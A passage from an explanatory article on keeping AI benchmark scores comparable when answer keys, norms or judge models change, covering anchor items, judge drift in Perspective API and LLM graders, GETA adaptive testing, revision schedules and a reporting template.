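A handful of anchors isn't enough. If two models differ on 10% of the anchors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 percentage points with 50 anchors and 1.6 with 400. Anchors are also the items most likely to leak into training data, because they stay in use the longest. Keeping some unpublished is sensible, because evaluators can then check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones.

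Adding a constant to old scores may not convert them to the new scale, because a revision can stretch the scale as well as shift it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven models on METR's two versions. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With only seven models, this estimate is imprecise, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 23 to 31 models scored on both versions. Few evaluators have that many, so re-marking old answers is much safer than converting old scores.

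### Whether rankings survive a revision

Some evaluators care less about scores than about which system is best. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a year of changes to code and documentation would alter the ranking of 14 document-retrieval systems. They used 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. The systems searched the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of ten collections of code and documentation.

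LangChain's own collection shrank by 67%, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. A judge model reassessed which documents supported each of the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions. All but one still had support in 2025, often because the material now appeared in another project's collection.

The rankings mostly stayed the same. Kuissi and colleagues measured how closely they agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so tau can be converted into the number of pairs whose order changed.

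| What the measure rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant documents in the top 50 results | 0.978 | 1 |
| Relevant, varied results in the top 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Covering all the key facts in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

On the last measure, one system dropped from fifth place to ninth. Scores could also fall without much effect on the ranking. BM25, an older keyword method, came last on this measure in both years, but its coverage fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

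This is reassuring for a test whose source documents move around, but less so for one whose correct answers change. The researchers reused the key facts from 2024, so a system needed to find the same information in both years. They acknowledge that in other fields the answer may change, and that evaluators may then have to write new key facts for each date. In the housing example the ranking did reverse, with the old model leading by four points on the old key and trailing by 16 on the new one.

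### When the judge changes

Scores can change even if the model, the questions and the key all stay the same. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic text is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, and users couldn't stay with an earlier version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore old text. One dataset contained about 99,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them offensively. In the scores published in 2020, 21,744 openings counted as toxic. By February 2023 only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper reports 49%, which doesn't match its counts).

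They also rescored the saved answers of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of answers scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though its answers were the same.

Changing attitudes to offensive language don't explain all of this. The score for the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and presumably nobody was offended by it in 2020, so here the retraining corrected a mistake. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell how much of the overall fall came from such corrections and how much from a new view of what is toxic.

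Pozzobon and colleagues recommend dating every score and re-marking old answers before comparing them with new ones. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest that the judge re-mark a control set of texts with each addition. If those marks change, the evaluator should re-mark every model's answers.

Nobody will be able to do this with Perspective once the service closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a reference point for old results. But the archive can't score a new model's answers, so any benchmark that depends on the service will need a replacement.

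Language model judges may also grade by what they learned in training instead of by the key. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 of them by replacing the reference answers with different ones. The judges then graded some answers that matched the replacement and some that matched the original.

On questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98% to 90% when the answer in the key was replaced with a plausible alternative, and from 97% to 64% when it was replaced with a random name or term. GPT-5 lost less than half a point with plausible replacements and 2.4 points with random ones. An amended rule is more like a plausible replacement, so the smaller losses are the better guide. The judges were especially likely to reject answers that matched the replacement, a mistake that would penalise an up-to-date model. They were almost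 as accurate as normal when the replacement matched the answer they would have given.

The effect was weaker for fast-changing facts than for settled ones, perhaps because the judges were less sure of the fast-changing ones. A rule that stood for decades before it was amended could therefore cause more trouble than one that changes every year.

*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when marking. It agreed with a human marker at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans. *Task Matters* warns that stronger models may not solve the problem, but GPT-5's results suggest that some nearly do.

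An evaluator can test a judge before using it with a revised key. For the item on rent notices, the judge should accept "60 days" and reject "30 days" when the reference answer is 60 days, and do the opposite when the reference answer is 30 days. Running these four checks on every changed item will show whether the judge follows the key.

**The judge's prompt should include the dated key.** It should give the correct answer, the text of the rule and the dates when it was in force, and tell the judge to follow them even if they conflict with what the judge learned in training. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on plausible FreshQA replacements only from 8.4 points to 7.4. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 2.1, but slightly increased the loss on random replacements.

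**Pinning the judge's version helps keep scores comparable.** Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service has only a "latest" version name, and the model behind that name may change. A dated snapshot is better, though its provider may withdraw it. An evaluator can keep an open-weight judge indefinitely. A pinned judge's knowledge gets older every year, so the judge depends increasingly on the dated answer key.

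When the judge has to change, the old and new judges should mark the same saved answers against the same key. If the old judge gives a model 84 and the new one gives it 81, the change of judge lowers that model's score by three points. Other models' scores may rise or fall by different amounts, so each model's answers need re-marking.

### When models outgrow the test

Evaluators also revise tests because models have memorised the questions or because nearly all of them score full marks. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, call this the "evaluation chronoeffect". Their method, GETA, writes new questions about bias, ethics and toxicity to suit each model's level. It relies on a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model gives an acceptable answer:

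P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

Here a is how well the model conforms to the values, b is the difficulty of the item, and c is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If c is 1 and a is three units above b, the model will pass about 95% of the time, so the result provides little information. An item is most informative when a equals b, which gives the model a 50% chance of passing.

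GETA starts with a rough estimate of *a* for each model being tested. A small language model writes items whose difficulty roughly matches those estimates, and all the models being tested answer them. GETA uses the answers to estimate how hard the items were, updates its estimates of *a*, and repeats the process, ten times in the experiments. Items that turn out much harder or easier than intended are used to train the small language model.

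GETA's results for eight models from 2023 and 2024 differed sharply from those of a static test. On social bias, the smaller of two Llama 2 models came last on the static test and first on GETA. The researchers found bias in 40% of the smaller model's answers and 81% of the larger one's, which supports GETA's ordering of the pair.

How much the new questions contributed is less clear. On the paper's overall measure of agreement with other safety tests, which runs from 0 to 1, GETA scored 0.875 and a version that picked items from a fixed pool scored 0.859, so most of the agreement came from the statistics. The published scores are also relative, with the best of the eight models getting 1 and the worst getting 0. Adding a ninth model could change the other models' scores, so these figures are unsuitable for comparing one year with another.

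GETA makes the questions harder but doesn't update the norm they test. If views about what counts as a biased remark changed, GETA would keep generating harder questions about the old standard. An evaluator who updates the norm and makes the questions harder at the same time won't know which change caused a fall in scores. It is best to make the two revisions separately and record the reason for each. Correcting a mistake in the answer key is a different kind of revision, because the old scores were wrong even when they were recorded.

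| Reason for the revision | Status of the old scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The norm changed | Still right for their date | Re-mark saved answers on the new key and keep both scores |
| The key contained a mistake | Wrong from the start | Re-mark saved answers and correct the old scores |
| Models outgrew the questions | Still right for the old questions | Run old and new models on the new questions, with anchors |

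### How often to revise

The observed rate of change suggests a schedule. If a share d of the answers changed over the last T months, and the evaluator will tolerate a share q being out of date, the longest acceptable gap between revisions is:

T × ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − d)

In the housing example, 20% of the answers changed. If that took 12 months and the evaluator will tolerate a 5% change, the gap between revisions is 12 × ln(0.95) / ln(0.80), or about 2.8 months, so a quarterly revision is about right. If only 4% had changed in a year, the gap would be 15 months.

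The tolerance for outdated items should depend on how the scores will be used. If 5% of the items are out of date, for example, correcting them could reverse a lead of less than 10 points.

The estimate is rough, because 20 changes in 100 items are compatible with a true yearly rate of 13% to 29%, and so with a gap of 1.8 to 4.3 months. The formula also assumes that answers change one by one at a steady rate, but a new housing act could change 30 of them at once. For laws and written policies, the evaluator should also watch for amendments and prepare new answers before the amendments take effect. For public opinion, revising more often than new surveys appear is of little use.

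### A template for reporting a result

Costa lists what a benchmark score depends on: the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or tools, the computing budget, the judge and the date. When the norm can change, a report should also give the as-of date, the reason for the latest revision and the scores on both answer keys. Here is a completed example for the new housing model, with invented details.

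| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Assistant B, snapshot of 12 January 2026 |
| Knowledge cutoff | June 2025, as stated by the developer |
| Conditions | No web search, standard prompt, one answer per question |
| Date of test | 2 February 2026 |
| Norm and as-of date | City housing rules in force on 1 February 2026 |
| Key | Version 2; 20 of 100 answers changed because the rules did |
| Judge | Pinned snapshot, with the dated key in its prompt; passed all four checks on 19 of the 20 changed items |
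| Score | 84% |
| Old model, old and new key | 80%, 68% |
| New model, old and new key | 76%, 84% |
| Model's contribution | −4 on the old key, +16 on the new key |
| Anchor items (80) | Old model 80%, new model 87.5% |
| Changed items (20), new key | Old model 20%, new model 70% |
| Next revision | 1 May 2026, or sooner if the rules change |

If there is room for only one comparison, it should be 84% against 68%, because those scores measure both models against the current rules.
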